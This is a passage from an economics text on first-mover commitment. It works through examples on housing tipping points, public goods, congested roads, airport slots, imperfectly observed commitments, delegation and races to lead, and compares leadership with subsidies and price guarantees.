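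Persistence is useful evidence in manufacturing, where a firm can close a plant once the subsidy stops. It is weaker evidence in housing, because homes stand for decades whether or not the district has tipped. New building permits issued after the large developer has finished would be more informative than the number of homes.

The model's most distinctive prediction is that the number of followers jumps once the first project passes a certain size. In the model district, a developer who builds 500 homes may get no followers, while one who builds just over 600 gets 400. If the market has only one stable outcome, there should be no such jump. In 2008, David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein found a similar pattern in American census data, where a neighbourhood's racial composition changes abruptly once the minority share passes a point somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent. Rangan proposes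 looking for such jumps in housing supply. This would need data on many districts with projects of different sizes, including those too small to attract followers, which cities have less reason to publicise.

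## Commitment that followers can offset: public goods and congested roads

Small builders follow once a large developer has passed the tipping point, but people who share the cost of a park or the space on a road often do less because someone else has already acted. A first mover in such a market may achieve nothing, or make things worse, even if the market is badly inefficient to begin with.

### A leader who leaves others to pay

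A public good is something everyone can use, whoever paid for it, without leaving less for others. Suppose Ada and Ben own shops on a dark lane where each street lamp costs €1,000. G lamps are worth 10·ln G to Ada and 8·ln G to Ben, in thousands of euros, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more lamp is worth about 10/G to Ada and 8/G to Ben. The best number is 18, where these two values add up to the cost of a lamp.

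If Ada and Ben decide at the same time, Ada pays for ten lamps, because beyond that another is worth only €1,000 to her. Another lamp would be worth only €800 to Ben, so he pays for none. In 1994 Hal Varian worked out what happens when people decide in turn. If Ada goes first, she can pay for nothing, knowing that Ben will then buy eight lamps.

| | Paid for by Ada | Paid for by Ben | Lamps | Ada's surplus (€ thousand) | Ben's surplus (€ thousand) | Welfare (€ thousand) |
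|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose together | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.0 | 18.4 | 31.4 |
| Ada goes first | 0 | 8 | 8 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 29.4 |
| First best | | | 18 | | | 34.0 |

With ten lamps on the lane, another would be worth €1,800 to the two of them and cost €1,000, so the wedge is positive. But Ada uses the first move to reduce the number of lamps, when the lane already has too few.

If Ben goes first, he does no harm, because he pays for nothing and Ada buys ten lamps, as before. Ada's tactic also depends on Ben caring enough about the lamps. If he would buy only three for himself, she would rather pay for ten than live with three. Varian found that the person who cares less will pay more to go first. Here the first move is worth about €9,800 to Ben and €7,800 to Ada, so Ben would win an auction for it and the lane would keep its ten lamps.

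A generous leader can also fail to increase the total. If Ada buys her lamps first, Ben buys one fewer for each of her first eight. If she buys five, he buys three, and the lane is no brighter than if she had bought none. Only the lamps she buys beyond the eighth add light.

Ben's response is one for one because we assumed that his wealth doesn't affect what a lamp is worth to him. Suppose instead that each has €30,000, and that a 1 per cent rise in spending on themselves matters as much as 1 per cent more lamps. Ben now cuts back by half a lamp for each one Ada buys. If they choose at the same time, they buy ten lamps each. If Ada goes first, she still buys none and Ben buys 15, so the total falls from 20 to 15. Varian proved that, with two donors who both want more of the public good as they get richer, the total is never higher when one goes first than when they choose at the same time.

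Ada also has to convince Ben that she won't buy lamps later. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, points out that a charity is unlikely to refuse a second gift. If Ada can add to her first gift while Ben is deciding, the total is the same as when they chose at the same time.

The result would be very different if they committed to a rate instead of an amount. Suppose each first commits to paying a share of the cost of the other's lamps, and they then decide how many to buy. In the only equilibrium, Ada pays five-ninths of the cost of Ben's lamps and Ben pays four-ninths of the cost of hers. Ada therefore pays about €556 and Ben about €444 for each lamp, whoever orders it. Those are the amounts the 18th lamp is worth to them, so they buy 18.

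### How people respond to a stingy first mover

In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (2009), Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues tested Varian's prediction with 192 students in Nottingham. In each of 15 rounds, a computer paired players at random within groups of eight, and each player divided 17 tokens between a private and a shared account. One player in each pair gained more from the shared account than the other.

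In one version, theory predicted that pairs would give 15 tokens if they chose at the same time and 6 if the player who gained more from the public good went first. They gave 14.3 and 10.2. Having that player go first reduced the total, but by less than half the predicted amount. In an earlier experiment by James Andreoni and others, the order made little difference by the end, though the predicted gap was only one token.

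First movers did not get the advantage that theory predicted. Followers often punished a tiny first contribution by giving less than would have been most profitable for themselves, but they were less willing to reward a generous one. In a version where the first mover was expected to pay for everything, the follower mostly let them do so. If this is typical, leaders free-ride less because they fear resentment, but generous leaders get little help from followers.

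The damaging order may also be rare when nobody imposes it. Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) let players choose when to give, and players, including those who valued the public good most, tended to wait rather than commit early to a small gift. This is encouraging for voluntary giving, but it doesn't help where one actor must go first, as when a large country announces its climate policy before its neighbours do.

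### A leader who knows more than the followers

Ben knew what a lamp was worth to him, but followers who are less sure, like the donors in the Florida appeal, may take a large early gift as a sign of quality.

In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) asks how a leader with a reason to mislead can get rational people to follow. In the model, only the leader of a team knows how productive effort will be. The leader gains from everyone's work, so the team has little reason to take the leader's word that effort is productive. Working hard is more convincing because the effort is a burden to the leader.

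Vesterlund applied the idea to fundraising. Suppose that two donors with €900 each think a charity is equally likely to be good or useless. The first can find out cheaply, and the second sees how much the first gives. Vesterlund's formulas give these amounts:

| | First donor | Second donor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether the charity is good | €100 | €100 | €200 |
| Everybody knows that it is good | €300 | €300 | €600 |
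| Only the first donor knows that it is good | €386 | €257 | €643 |

The first donor gives €386 because a smaller gift might come from a donor who hadn't checked the charity but hoped to be copied. The second donor offsets half of the extra €86, so the total still rises by €43. A good charity therefore raises more than it would if everyone already knew its quality, and a useless one gets nothing.

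This conclusion also depends on the first donor being able to give again. When the first gift is final, an informed leader has a reason to signal quality but also Ada's reason to hold back, and Vesterlund notes that the charity often does better by not announcing the gift. Hermalin's leader doesn't face that problem because team members in his model don't work less when others work more.

Informed leaders do get others to contribute, at least in a simple laboratory game. Potters et al. (2005) found that contributions were larger when an informed player went first, but followers might have been returning a favour rather than responding to the leader's information. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated the two explanations. In each round, two players could each keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution paid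 each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. At 30 pence, contributing benefits the pair, who receive 60 pence in total, but leaves the contributor 10 pence worse off.

A follower who knows only the odds expects 30 pence back from contributing, so he keeps his 40 pence. But if he sees an informed leader contribute, he can rule out a return of zero, so he expects 45 pence and contributes too. The leader can foresee this, so she gains by contributing even when the return is 30 pence, because the two contributions together give her 60 pence instead of the 40 she would have kept.

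| | Contributions per session when followers saw the leader's choice | When they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader knew the return | 117 | 77 |
| Both players knew the return | 81 | 87 |

When only the leader knew the return on contributions and it was 30 pence, 75 per cent of leaders contributed when followers could see their choice and 15 per cent when they could not. Joint earnings rose from 78 to 91 per cent of the maximum. When both players knew the return, letting the follower see the leader's choice first made no significant difference. Followers matched a contribution at the 30-pence return only a third of the time, just enough for the leader to break even on average.

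Other experiments do find that leaders without private information raise contributions. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) combined data from 14 experiments, in which players gave on average 38 per cent of their tokens without a leader and 51 per cent with one. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), another meta-analysis, found that followers give about 79 per cent of what the leader gives.

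These results don't contradict Varian's, because the games are different. In the experiments that Eisenkopf and Kölpin analysed, a token given to the group returns the same amount however much others have given. A selfish follower therefore gives nothing whatever the leader does, and can't offset the leader's gift by giving less. Any response to the leader comes from a sense of fairness or from hopes about later rounds. The groups also stayed together, whereas Potters and colleagues kept changing the pairs. *Leadership in Teams*, another test of Hermalin's ideas, likewise found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through information. It used repeated play, which Potters and colleagues think gives reciprocity more scope.

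Setting an example also lowers the leader's earnings. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, leaders gave 60 per cent of their tokens and followers gave 48 per cent, so leaders earned less. A group can gain from having a leader even though few of its members would want to lead.

### Drivers who refill an empty road

On a congested road, the followers are other drivers, who each pick the fastest route. *Selfish Routing* (Roughgarden, 2002) studies networks where nobody can dictate every driver's route and these individual choices can make everyone's journey worse.

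A standard example has two roads between the same towns. The wide road takes one hour however many people use it. The narrow road's travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it, and everyone needs an hour. Average travel time is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when half the drivers take each road. Drivers don't choose this split on their own because each ignores the delay they cause to others on the narrow road.

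Now suppose that a public-spirited leader controls a quarter of the cars and commits to sending them along the wide road. The others stay on the narrow road, which now takes 45 minutes, and the average falls to 0.81 hours. A company with half the cars that cares only about its own journeys will achieve the same average. If it sends y of the traffic along the wide road, its cars spend a total of

y + (½ − y)(1 − y)

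hours on the road, which is lowest when y is a quarter. The company moves half of its cars because they were delaying its other cars.

If the wide road takes only half an hour, these gains disappear. Drivers who choose for themselves split evenly between the roads, and everyone takes half an hour. Putting a quarter of them on the narrow road would minimize the average time, at 0.44 hours. But when the leader moves cars off the narrow road, drivers from the wide road take their place until both roads take half an hour again.

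| Share of traffic that a public-spirited leader controls | Average time if the wide road takes an hour | Average time if the wide road takes half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Three-quarters | 0.75 | 0.44 |

In the first case, all the other drivers are already on the narrow road, so none can move onto it and replace the leader's cars. In the second, the leader has no effect until it controls more than half the traffic, because only then are there too few independent drivers to offset its choice.

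In 1997, Yannis Korilis, Aurel Lazar and Ariel Orda asked when a manager who controls part of the traffic can bring a whole network to its best state. In our example the manager needs half the traffic in one case and three-quarters in the other. Roughgarden proved a guarantee for parallel roads that holds whatever share α of the traffic the leader controls. The leader works out the best split of all traffic, then fills the slowest roads in that split first. Average travel time is then at most 1/α times the best possible, or 4/(3 + α) times if travel times rise linearly with traffic. In the linear case, a leader with a quarter of the traffic can keep the average within about 1.23 times the best.

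That guarantee can hold even when the leader improves nothing. When the wide road takes half an hour, a leader with a quarter of the traffic has no effect, yet the average travel time is only 1.14 times the best, well within the limit. In more complicated networks, even a guarantee of this sort can be impossible: Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, constructed networks in which no strategy by the leader keeps the average within a fixed multiple of the best.

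Vehicle fleets and navigation services could give one operator control of many routes. In 2018 Guni Sharon, Peter Stone and others used models of several large road networks to calculate what share of drivers a manager would need to direct to achieve the best flow. The share ranged from 13 to 54 per cent, so a city's layout matters greatly. A fleet that chose routes to reduce total travel time would also have trouble keeping its customers. In the first example its cars take an hour while everyone else takes 45 minutes, and passengers who notice will switch to a competitor.

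### Do dominant airlines limit their own delays?

Economists have argued for years about whether rivals respond in a similar way at busy airports and cancel the restraint of large airlines. Suppose that 40 flights use an airport in its busiest hour, and that one more would cost each of them €50 in delays, or €2,000 in total. If one airline runs 25 of the 40, €1,250 of the cost of an extra flight falls on its own planes. An airline that takes this into account needs a congestion charge of only €750. If the airport charged the full €2,000, the airline would act as though an extra flight did €3,250 of harm, and would fly too little. Buchanan's tax on a polluting monopolist has the same problem.

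In 1995 Joseph Daniel tested whether a dominant airline limits its own delays, using data from Minneapolis–St Paul, the hub of Northwest Airlines. The traffic fitted a model in which Northwest ignored the delays it caused to its own flights. In 2002 Jan Brueckner argued the opposite from theory. When a few airlines choose their flights at the same time, each takes its rivals' schedules as given and expects that cancelling one of its own flights would shorten the queue, so it takes into account the delay that each flight causes its other flights.

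Brueckner and Kurt Van Dender showed in 2008 that both could be right. Suppose the dominant airline moves first and competes with a fringe of small airlines whose flights passengers consider just as good. If the dominant airline gives up a flight in the busy hour, a small airline will add one, and the queue will stay as long as before. The dominant airline therefore gains nothing from restraint and should pay the full €2,000. If passengers prefer the dominant airline's flights, rivals replace only some of those it withdraws, and the right charge is between €750 and €2,000.

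So the airport can't decide how much to charge the airline from its market share alone. The airport also needs to know how many flights rivals would add if the airline cut one. It may be able to learn this from past cuts unrelated to congestion, such as those caused by a strike or a grounded fleet.

### The size and sign of the response

If the leader and its followers do the same thing with the same wedge w, the welfare formula reduces to

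dW/dx_L = w(1 + r),

where r is the change in the followers' total when the leader does one unit more. The direction of the leader's own move matters as well. Ada did harm by doing less of something with a positive wedge, while the public-spirited fleet did good by doing less of something with a negative one.

| Followers' response to one more unit (r) | Change in the total | Example |
|---|---|---|
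| Below −1 | Falls | Some donors who don't know one another's tastes |
| −1 | None | Ben, up to the eighth lamp |
| Between −1 and 0 | Rises by less than one | Ben, when his wealth affects his choice |
| 0 | Rises by one | Drivers with no reason to leave the narrow road |
| Above 0 | Rises by more than one | Followers of an informed leader |

The result in the first row is possible because crowding out, in which people give less when money comes from elsewhere, can be more than one for one. Barbieri and Malueg show that this can happen when donors' tastes are known only to themselves.

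The followers' response can also change with the size of the commitment. Ben's response is −1 up to the eighth lamp and zero after that, because he has nothing left to cut. Similarly, independent drivers stop refilling the narrow road once they are all on it. Someone judging a leader should therefore ask how much the followers could still cut or add. A small trial may show no effect even though a commitment three times as large would work.

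## Checking that the commitment is seen, binding and not fought over

Ben bought eight street lamps only because he knew that Ada had bought none and would not buy any later. If followers cannot see what the leader has done, or expect the leader to undo it, they behave as though nobody had gone first. Rivals can also use up the welfare gain by competing to be the leader.

### Why fewer options can be worth more

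*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits Thomas Schelling with first explaining, in 1956, how a bargainer can gain from having less freedom of choice. Suppose a seller would accept €200,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to €240,000. The seller signs a contract to pay a neighbour €50,000 if he sells for less than €235,000. Selling below that price would leave him with less than €185,000, so he would rather keep the house. A buyer who has seen the contract can either pay €235,000 or go without the house.

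Welfare hasn't risen, because the house would have been sold anyway. Welfare falls if the buyer has meanwhile signed a contract of her own with a €50,000 penalty for paying more than €205,000. Then no price suits both of them, and the €40,000 gain from the sale is lost.

A leader can make a choice hard to reverse by sinking money into something it cannot resell, signing a contract with an outsider, handing the decision to a delegate with different incentives, or staking its reputation. People may not immediately see how such a device helps them. In Poulsen (2007), *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, players could commit to not seeing what their opponent would demand, and they took a long time to learn that doing so helped them.

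### Do the followers see it?

Kyle Bagwell argued that even a tiny flaw in what followers see can eliminate the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's numbers in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. For example, the leader might be choosing between a large and an ordinary plant, and the follower whether to hold back. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower holds back | Follower competes fully |
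|---|---|---|
| Large plant | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Ordinary plant | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader does better with the ordinary plant whatever the follower does, so the follower competes fully and each gets 4. If the follower sees the plant before choosing, it holds back when the plant is large, so the leader builds a large plant and gets 5.

If the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, building the large plant for certain is no longer an equilibrium. The follower would expect the large plant and dismiss any report of an ordinary one as a mistake. But if the follower holds back whatever the report, the leader does better with the ordinary plant, which earns it 6. Building the ordinary plant for certain is an equilibrium, because the follower ignores any report of a large one and the leader has no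 reason to change. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage.

The argument assumes pure strategies, in which nobody chooses at random. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, and that its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. The leader builds the large plant 99 per cent of the time. The follower always holds back after a report of a large plant. A report of an ordinary plant is equally likely to be true (a 1 per cent chance of an ordinary plant, reported correctly 99 per cent of the time) or false (a 99 per cent chance of a large plant, misreported 1 per cent of the time), so the follower is indifferent between holding back and not, and holds back 49 per cent of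 the time.

Overall, the follower holds back 99.5 per cent of the time when the leader builds a large plant and 49.5 per cent of the time when it builds an ordinary one. The leader's payoff is 3 + 2 × 0.995 from a large plant and 4 + 2 × 0.495 from an ordinary one. Both equal 4.99, so the leader is willing to randomise and loses almost nothing. The follower has a reason to read the reports only because the leader occasionally builds an ordinary plant. This equilibrium exists as long as the reports are right at least three-quarters of the time.

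In a third equilibrium, the leader builds the large plant only 1 per cent of the time, so choosing among the equilibria on theoretical grounds requires a further argument. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had 142 students in Berlin play a similar game, with a new opponent in each round.

| Chance that the report is wrong | Leaders choosing the large quantity, first round | Last round |
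|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Beginners facing 10 per cent noise behaved roughly as Bagwell predicted, but experienced players did not. Followers mostly trusted the report. They held back in all but 16 of the 212 cases where it showed the large quantity, and leaders learned to rely on this. These players chose between two quantities. Hildenbrand describes a later experiment with 20, in which noise again made little difference and the results resembled those of ordinary leader-follower markets, where followers often punish a greedy leader.

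Observing a commitment can also cost money. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, study rivals who spend money to win a prize, such as a monopoly licence. A follower who is sure what the leader has spent will not pay even one euro to confirm it. The leader knows this, so it spends what it would have spent if both had chosen at the same time, and loses the advantage of moving first. Randomising could give the follower a reason to look, but in this model the leader always has a single most profitable amount and chooses it. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to the standard models of quantity and price competition, and finds that the advantage returns if players make mistakes. In a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, commitment kept most of its value when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive.

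The result is different if the follower can see how well the leader's effort turned out. A long jumper who goes second learns something from the distance of the first jump even if she knows how hard her rival tried, because the distance depends partly on luck. Morgan and Várdy show that the leader then keeps the whole advantage despite the follower's small cost of looking. A developer who wants others to follow should therefore probably show finished homes and sales figures as well as a budget.

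Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) point out in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on followers having no doubt at all about what the leader will do. This seems to me the decisive reply to him.

Real followers are nearly always somewhat unsure what the leader has chosen, so they have a reason to look. In one example, the follower sees the leader's choice with probability p, and the leader does not know whether it is being watched. Leading with a large quantity earns the leader 7. Choosing the ordinary quantity instead would earn it 6 if the follower is watching and 10 if not. The leader sticks to the large quantity only if 6p + 10(1 − p) is at most 7, so p must be at least three-quarters.

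When firms can choose any quantity, the leader's advantage shrinks gradually as the follower becomes less likely to see the leader's output. Take the two firms from the quantity section, where each unit costs €10 and the price is 100 − Q. If the follower sees the leader's output with probability p, and knows when it hasn't seen it, the leader makes 90/(3 − p) units. The leader makes 45 units if the follower always sees its output, 36 if the probability is one half, and 30, the Cournot output, if the follower never sees it. With a probability of one half, leadership raises welfare by €86, compared with €197 when the follower always sees the leader's output.

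In a real case, a commitment passes this check only if followers would find out that the leader had done something unexpected in time to change their plans. It fails if they place their orders before they can look, or rely entirely on the leader's own announcement.

### Does it bind in the right direction?

Once the follower in that market has settled on 22.5 units, the leader would like to cut its own output from 45 units to 33.75, which would raise its profit by €127. A contract to deliver at least 45 units prevents this, but a promise to make no more than 45 still allows it, so both firms end up making 30. A price leader is instead tempted to cut its price, so it needs a commitment that stops the price from falling.

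A penalty for cutting output has to be at least €127 to hold the leader to 45 units, but a €50 penalty lets it credibly commit to about 39. Its profit is then €997, compared with €900 under Cournot competition and €1,013 with full commitment, and welfare is about €130 higher than under Cournot. Reputation can replace the penalty if the firms compete every year. A leader that breaks its commitment gains €127 once, then loses the extra €113 a year it earned from leading. Ignoring interest, keeping the commitment pays if the market has at least a 53 per cent chance of surviving each year.

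Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study leaders who can commit only to a range of actions and choose within it later. If the available ranges cover all the possibilities without gaps or overlaps, the leader does no worse than in the least favourable Cournot outcome and no better than with full commitment. Limiting the leader's options can also raise welfare. Suppose the only commitment available is a contract for at least 55 units. The leader signs it, since it earns €963, and total output rises to 72.5 units. Welfare is €3,897, €100 more than if the leader could have committed to its preferred quantity.

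Ranges with gaps can leave the leader worse off than having no chance to commit. In one of their examples, each firm's unit costs fall as it grows, and both would make 455 units under Cournot competition (in convenient units). The leader must choose between a small plant, which makes more than 125 and up to 333 units, and an arrangement that allows any other amount. If it picks the arrangement, its rival may expect it to make only 125 and therefore make 729. The leader's best reply would be about 226, which the arrangement rules out. Of the amounts it allows, 125 earns the most, so the rival's expectation is self-fulfilling. To avoid this, the leader takes the small plant, makes 333 and earns about a third less than under Cournot competition.

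This is one of two equilibria and depends on a peculiar menu of options, so it shows what could happen more than what to expect. Such outcomes are possible whenever firms respond to each other strongly enough that the slopes of their best replies multiply to more than one half. In the market with a constant cost of €10, each firm cuts output by half a unit for each extra unit its rival makes, so the product is only a quarter, and no menu of this kind can push the leader below its Cournot profit.

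Whether a commitment binds depends on which way the leader will want to move after the followers have acted, how much it would gain, and what stops it. A plant that the owner can cheaply idle is not a binding commitment, and neither is a contract that both parties would be glad to cancel.

### Delegates and secret contracts

The risk that both firms try to lead matters most when a leader commits by delegating. In the 1980s John Vickers, Steven Sklivas, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that an owner can gain by paying a manager partly for sales, because the manager then produces more and rivals produce less. Suppose the price is 60 − Q and production costs nothing, so that two Cournot firms without bonuses make 20 units each. If one owner pays a bonus of 15 per unit, that firm makes 30 units and its rival 15, which is the leader-follower outcome. If both owners can pay bonuses,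 each chooses 12 per unit. Each firm then makes 24 units and earns 288 instead of 400, so buyers gain and the owners lose.

This works only if the contract stays as the rival saw it. Once the rival has settled on 15 units, the firm's most profitable output is 22.5 units, which earns 506 instead of 450. The owner can offer the manager part of the extra 56 to drop the bonus, and both gain. A rival that expects them to renegotiate in secret will ignore the published contract and make 20 units, so the firm loses its advantage. A contract binds better if the other party would lose from changing it, as a customer waiting for a delivery would.

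Publishing a contract isn't enough to gain an advantage if rivals refuse to give way. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested delegation with contracts that everyone could see and nobody could secretly change. They had 72 students play owners and managers for 15 "years". Owners chose the bonus contract only 16 to 27 per cent of the time, depending on how the experimenters matched the firms. They had good reason to avoid it, because when only one manager had a bonus, the other should in theory have cut back to 16 units but produced much more, so the bonus did not bring the expected advantage.

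### Who gets to go first?

So far we have assumed that one firm moves first. Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky asked in 1990 what happens when firms choose their own timing. In one of their games, each firm can commit to a quantity in the first period, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or wait and see. If we set aside strategies that waiting would match or beat, the equilibria in pure strategies have one firm leading and the other waiting. But when the two firms are alike, the game doesn't determine which one leads. If both commit to 45 units in the €10 market, the price falls to €10 and neither makes a profit. This mistake hurts only the firms, because buyers get the first-best output.

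In their other game, firms first announce when they will move and then produce in that order. With quantity competition, each would rather choose at the same time as its rival than follow, so both announce the first period and the result is Cournot competition.

Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, tested the first game in a market where theory predicts that a leader makes 12 units and a Cournot firm 8. Players committed early in 61 per cent of cases, but only a tenth of those early choices were 12 units. The most common quantities were 8 and 10, and players became more cooperative with practice. Total output averaged 17.7 units, more than in Cournot markets but less than in markets where the experimenters assigned the leader and follower roles. Hildenbrand reports that players failed to coordinate in about a quarter of rounds.

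Which firm leads can matter, because a high-cost leader may lower welfare. In theory, the low-cost firm is more likely to lead, since committing early is less risky for it. In an experiment by Miguel Fonseca and others that Hildenbrand describes, the low-cost firm led in 31 per cent of rounds and the high-cost firm in 18 per cent, and the firms chose simultaneously in the rest. A forecast that a particular firm will lead needs a reason why its rival won't, such as a patent or land that the expected leader already owns. Without one, Cournot competition is the safer forecast.

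### What a race can cost

When two firms both want to lead, they may spend real resources to be first. In 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. As long as leading is more profitable than following, each firm wants to adopt just before the other. This pushes the first adoption earlier, when the technology costs more, until the leader earns no more than the follower.

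In the €10 market the leader earns €1,013 and the follower €506, so moving first is worth €506. If building a plant a year earlier adds €100 to its cost and brings in no extra sales, the first firm builds about five years too soon. The table compares this with a milder contest, in which each firm's chance of leading equals its share of total lobbying spending. In that contest, each firm spends a quarter of the €506.

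| How the leader emerges | Resources used up | Welfare | Change from Cournot competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contest | 0 | 3,797 | +197 |
| Lobbying contest | 253 | 3,544 | −56 |
| Race until leading is no better than following | 506 | 3,291 | −309 |

Leadership adds only €197 to welfare, so the race to lead can use up more than two and a half times that amount. Firms will spend far more to win the prize than it is worth to society because most of it is profit taken from the follower. Money that only changes hands, such as a payment to the government for the right to go first, does not reduce welfare in this way.

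In a market with a tipping point, a commitment can raise welfare even when rivals spend much more competing to go first. In the housing district, the large developer earned €940 million by building 1,000 homes, and welfare rose by €1.408 billion. If rival developers spent that entire profit trying to go first, welfare would still be €468 million higher than in the low outcome, because buyers would keep their gains.

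The prize for leading is the difference between the leader's expected profit and the follower's. If the prize is smaller than the expected welfare gain, some of the gain remains even if firms spend the whole prize racing for the lead. If it is larger, the race could use up the entire gain. Several half-empty plants built ahead of demand, or heavy lobbying for a single permit, suggest that the race is already using up the gain. Where each firm would rather go second, as with coffee prices, firms don't race, and the sign of trouble is that they all wait.

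## Comparing a first mover with other remedies

A real commitment that nobody wastes money fighting over has so far been shown only to be better than doing nothing. A tax, a subsidy, a price cap or a promise of refunds might do better.

### Correcting a distortion at its source

When an economy has a single distortion, Bhagwati showed, the best remedy is a tax or subsidy that acts directly on it. Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* traces this "targeting principle" to an article that he and V. K. Ramaswami published in 1963. A less direct policy, such as the small tariff that helped an industry whose output benefits other producers, disturbs something else in the process. These are Bhagwati's rankings for two other distortions, again in a country that trades at fixed world prices:

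| Distortion | Best remedy | Helps less | Does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers charge buyers a premium over cost, on home and imported goods alike | Subsidy on consumption | Change in the tariff | Subsidy on output or inputs |
| One industry has to pay more than others for the same workers | Subsidy on its wages | Subsidy on output, then tariff | Subsidy on consumption |

A first mover is usually an indirect remedy. In the market where two sellers have costs of €10 a unit, a leader raised welfare from €3,600 to €3,797, out of a possible €4,050. A subsidy of €45 a unit would act on the distortion directly. Each seller would make 45 units, the price would fall to €10 and welfare would reach its maximum.

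But the subsidy would cost taxpayers €4,050, all of which the sellers would keep as profit. Taxes discourage work and trade elsewhere, and if raising a euro wastes more than about 6 cents, the leader is the better remedy. A price cap needs no tax money. Any cap from €10 up to €32.50 raises welfare more than the leader does, so a regulator who overestimated the sellers' cost by €20 and set the cap there would still do better than the leader. A cap of €9 would stop production because it is below the sellers' cost.

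Lipsey objects that nobody can correct all of a real economy's distortions at the source, and that removing only some of them brings back the second-best problem. Many distortions don't come from policy, so governments can't repeal them. A shop has some market power over customers who live nearby, for example, and a new product has development costs that a price equal to marginal cost would never recover. Lipsey thinks governments can sometimes soften the effects, however. People don't seek out information that costs more than it is worth to them, but a government could gather it once and sell it to everyone at a fraction of that cost.

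I think Bhagwati's rule is right about which remedy to consider first in a particular market, and Lipsey's objection is right about why we may have to settle for another. A first mover is most attractive where the direct remedy would need a lot of tax money or information that the authority doesn't have.

### Filling the housing district by other means

The district with 1,000 sites could settle at 200 homes or at 1,000, with a tipping point at 600. Rangan suggests that an authority could subsidise construction there or cover a developer's losses, but gives no amounts. We can work them out from the price of 0.24 + 2S² − S million euros and building costs that are spread evenly from zero to €600,000.

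Between 200 and 600 homes, building on the next site costs more than a home sells for. The gap is widest at 400 homes, where a home sells for €160,000 and building on the next site costs €240,000. A subsidy of just over €80,000 a home therefore makes further building profitable at every point and eliminates the low outcome. The authority pays about €80 million for 1,000 homes, most of it to builders who are about to sell for €1.24 million and no longer need the subsidy.

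A price guarantee can achieve the same result at no cost. If the authority promises to make up the difference whenever a home sells for less than €361,000, slightly more than 600 owners will build regardless of what they expect the others to do. The price then exceeds the guarantee, the rest of the owners build too, and the authority pays nothing. A lower guarantee can cost more, because at €300,000 the district may stop at 500 homes, which sell for €240,000 each, and the authority then has to pay out €30 million.

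A leader has to commit to just over 600 homes. It spends its own money and earns €940 million if it goes on to build all 1,000. Under the subsidy or the guarantee, the same profit goes to the owners of the 1,000 sites. Welfare is €1.44 billion in every case, before subtracting the cost of raising money for the subsidy.

The remedies differ more when somebody has misjudged the district. Suppose buyers don't care about density, so that the price is 0.24 − S and the market would settle at 150 homes. The subsidy leads to 200 homes and lowers welfare by about €2 million. The guarantee leads to just over 600 homes, although only 240 households would take one even for free. It lowers welfare by about €97 million and costs taxpayers more than €216 million. A leader that built 600 homes would waste as much, but it would lose its own money, so it has a strong reason to study demand first.

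To set the subsidy, the authority has to know the widest gap between price and cost. To offer the guarantee, it has to know the price at the tipping point and that people want to live in a dense district. To rely on a developer to move first, it has to judge whether the developer can build past the tipping point and whether the district would have filled up anyway.

The problem arises because nobody pays builders for the density they create, and none of these remedies changes that. Under Bhagwati's rule, builders would receive 4S² million euros a home, which is what one more home is worth to the neighbours. This would also remove the low outcome, but at 1,000 homes it would cost €4 million a home, or €4 billion in total, more than three times what the homes sell for. The cheaper remedies get the same 1,000 homes only because the district has no more sites. If it also had the marshy plot,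 where a home costs €2 million to build, €80,000 would not be enough to get that home built, although it is worth far more than it costs.

### Winning over some participants first

The €80 million subsidy is expensive because every builder gets the same amount. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied a person or firm that makes separate deals with many people, where each deal affects the others. Segal asked what happens if the dealmaker cannot count on everyone settling on its preferred outcome, or must offer everyone the same terms.

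One answer is to "divide and conquer", as Chan (2025) describes in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*. The dealmaker offers one person terms that are worth accepting whatever the others do. Each later person's offer is worth accepting as long as everyone before them accepts. People can work this out in advance, so everyone accepts.

In the district, roughly 200 owners will build without help, and the owners of the most expensive 400 sites will build once the others have. The authority needs to pay only the 400 or so in between, and each payment only has to make building worthwhile if everyone with a cheaper site builds. The 400th owner needs €80,000 and the 500th needs €60,000, and the payments total about €21 million. If a developer has already built on the cheapest 500 sites, the authority needs only about €3 million. A leader who is too small to tip the district may therefore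 still make it much cheaper for someone else to tip it.

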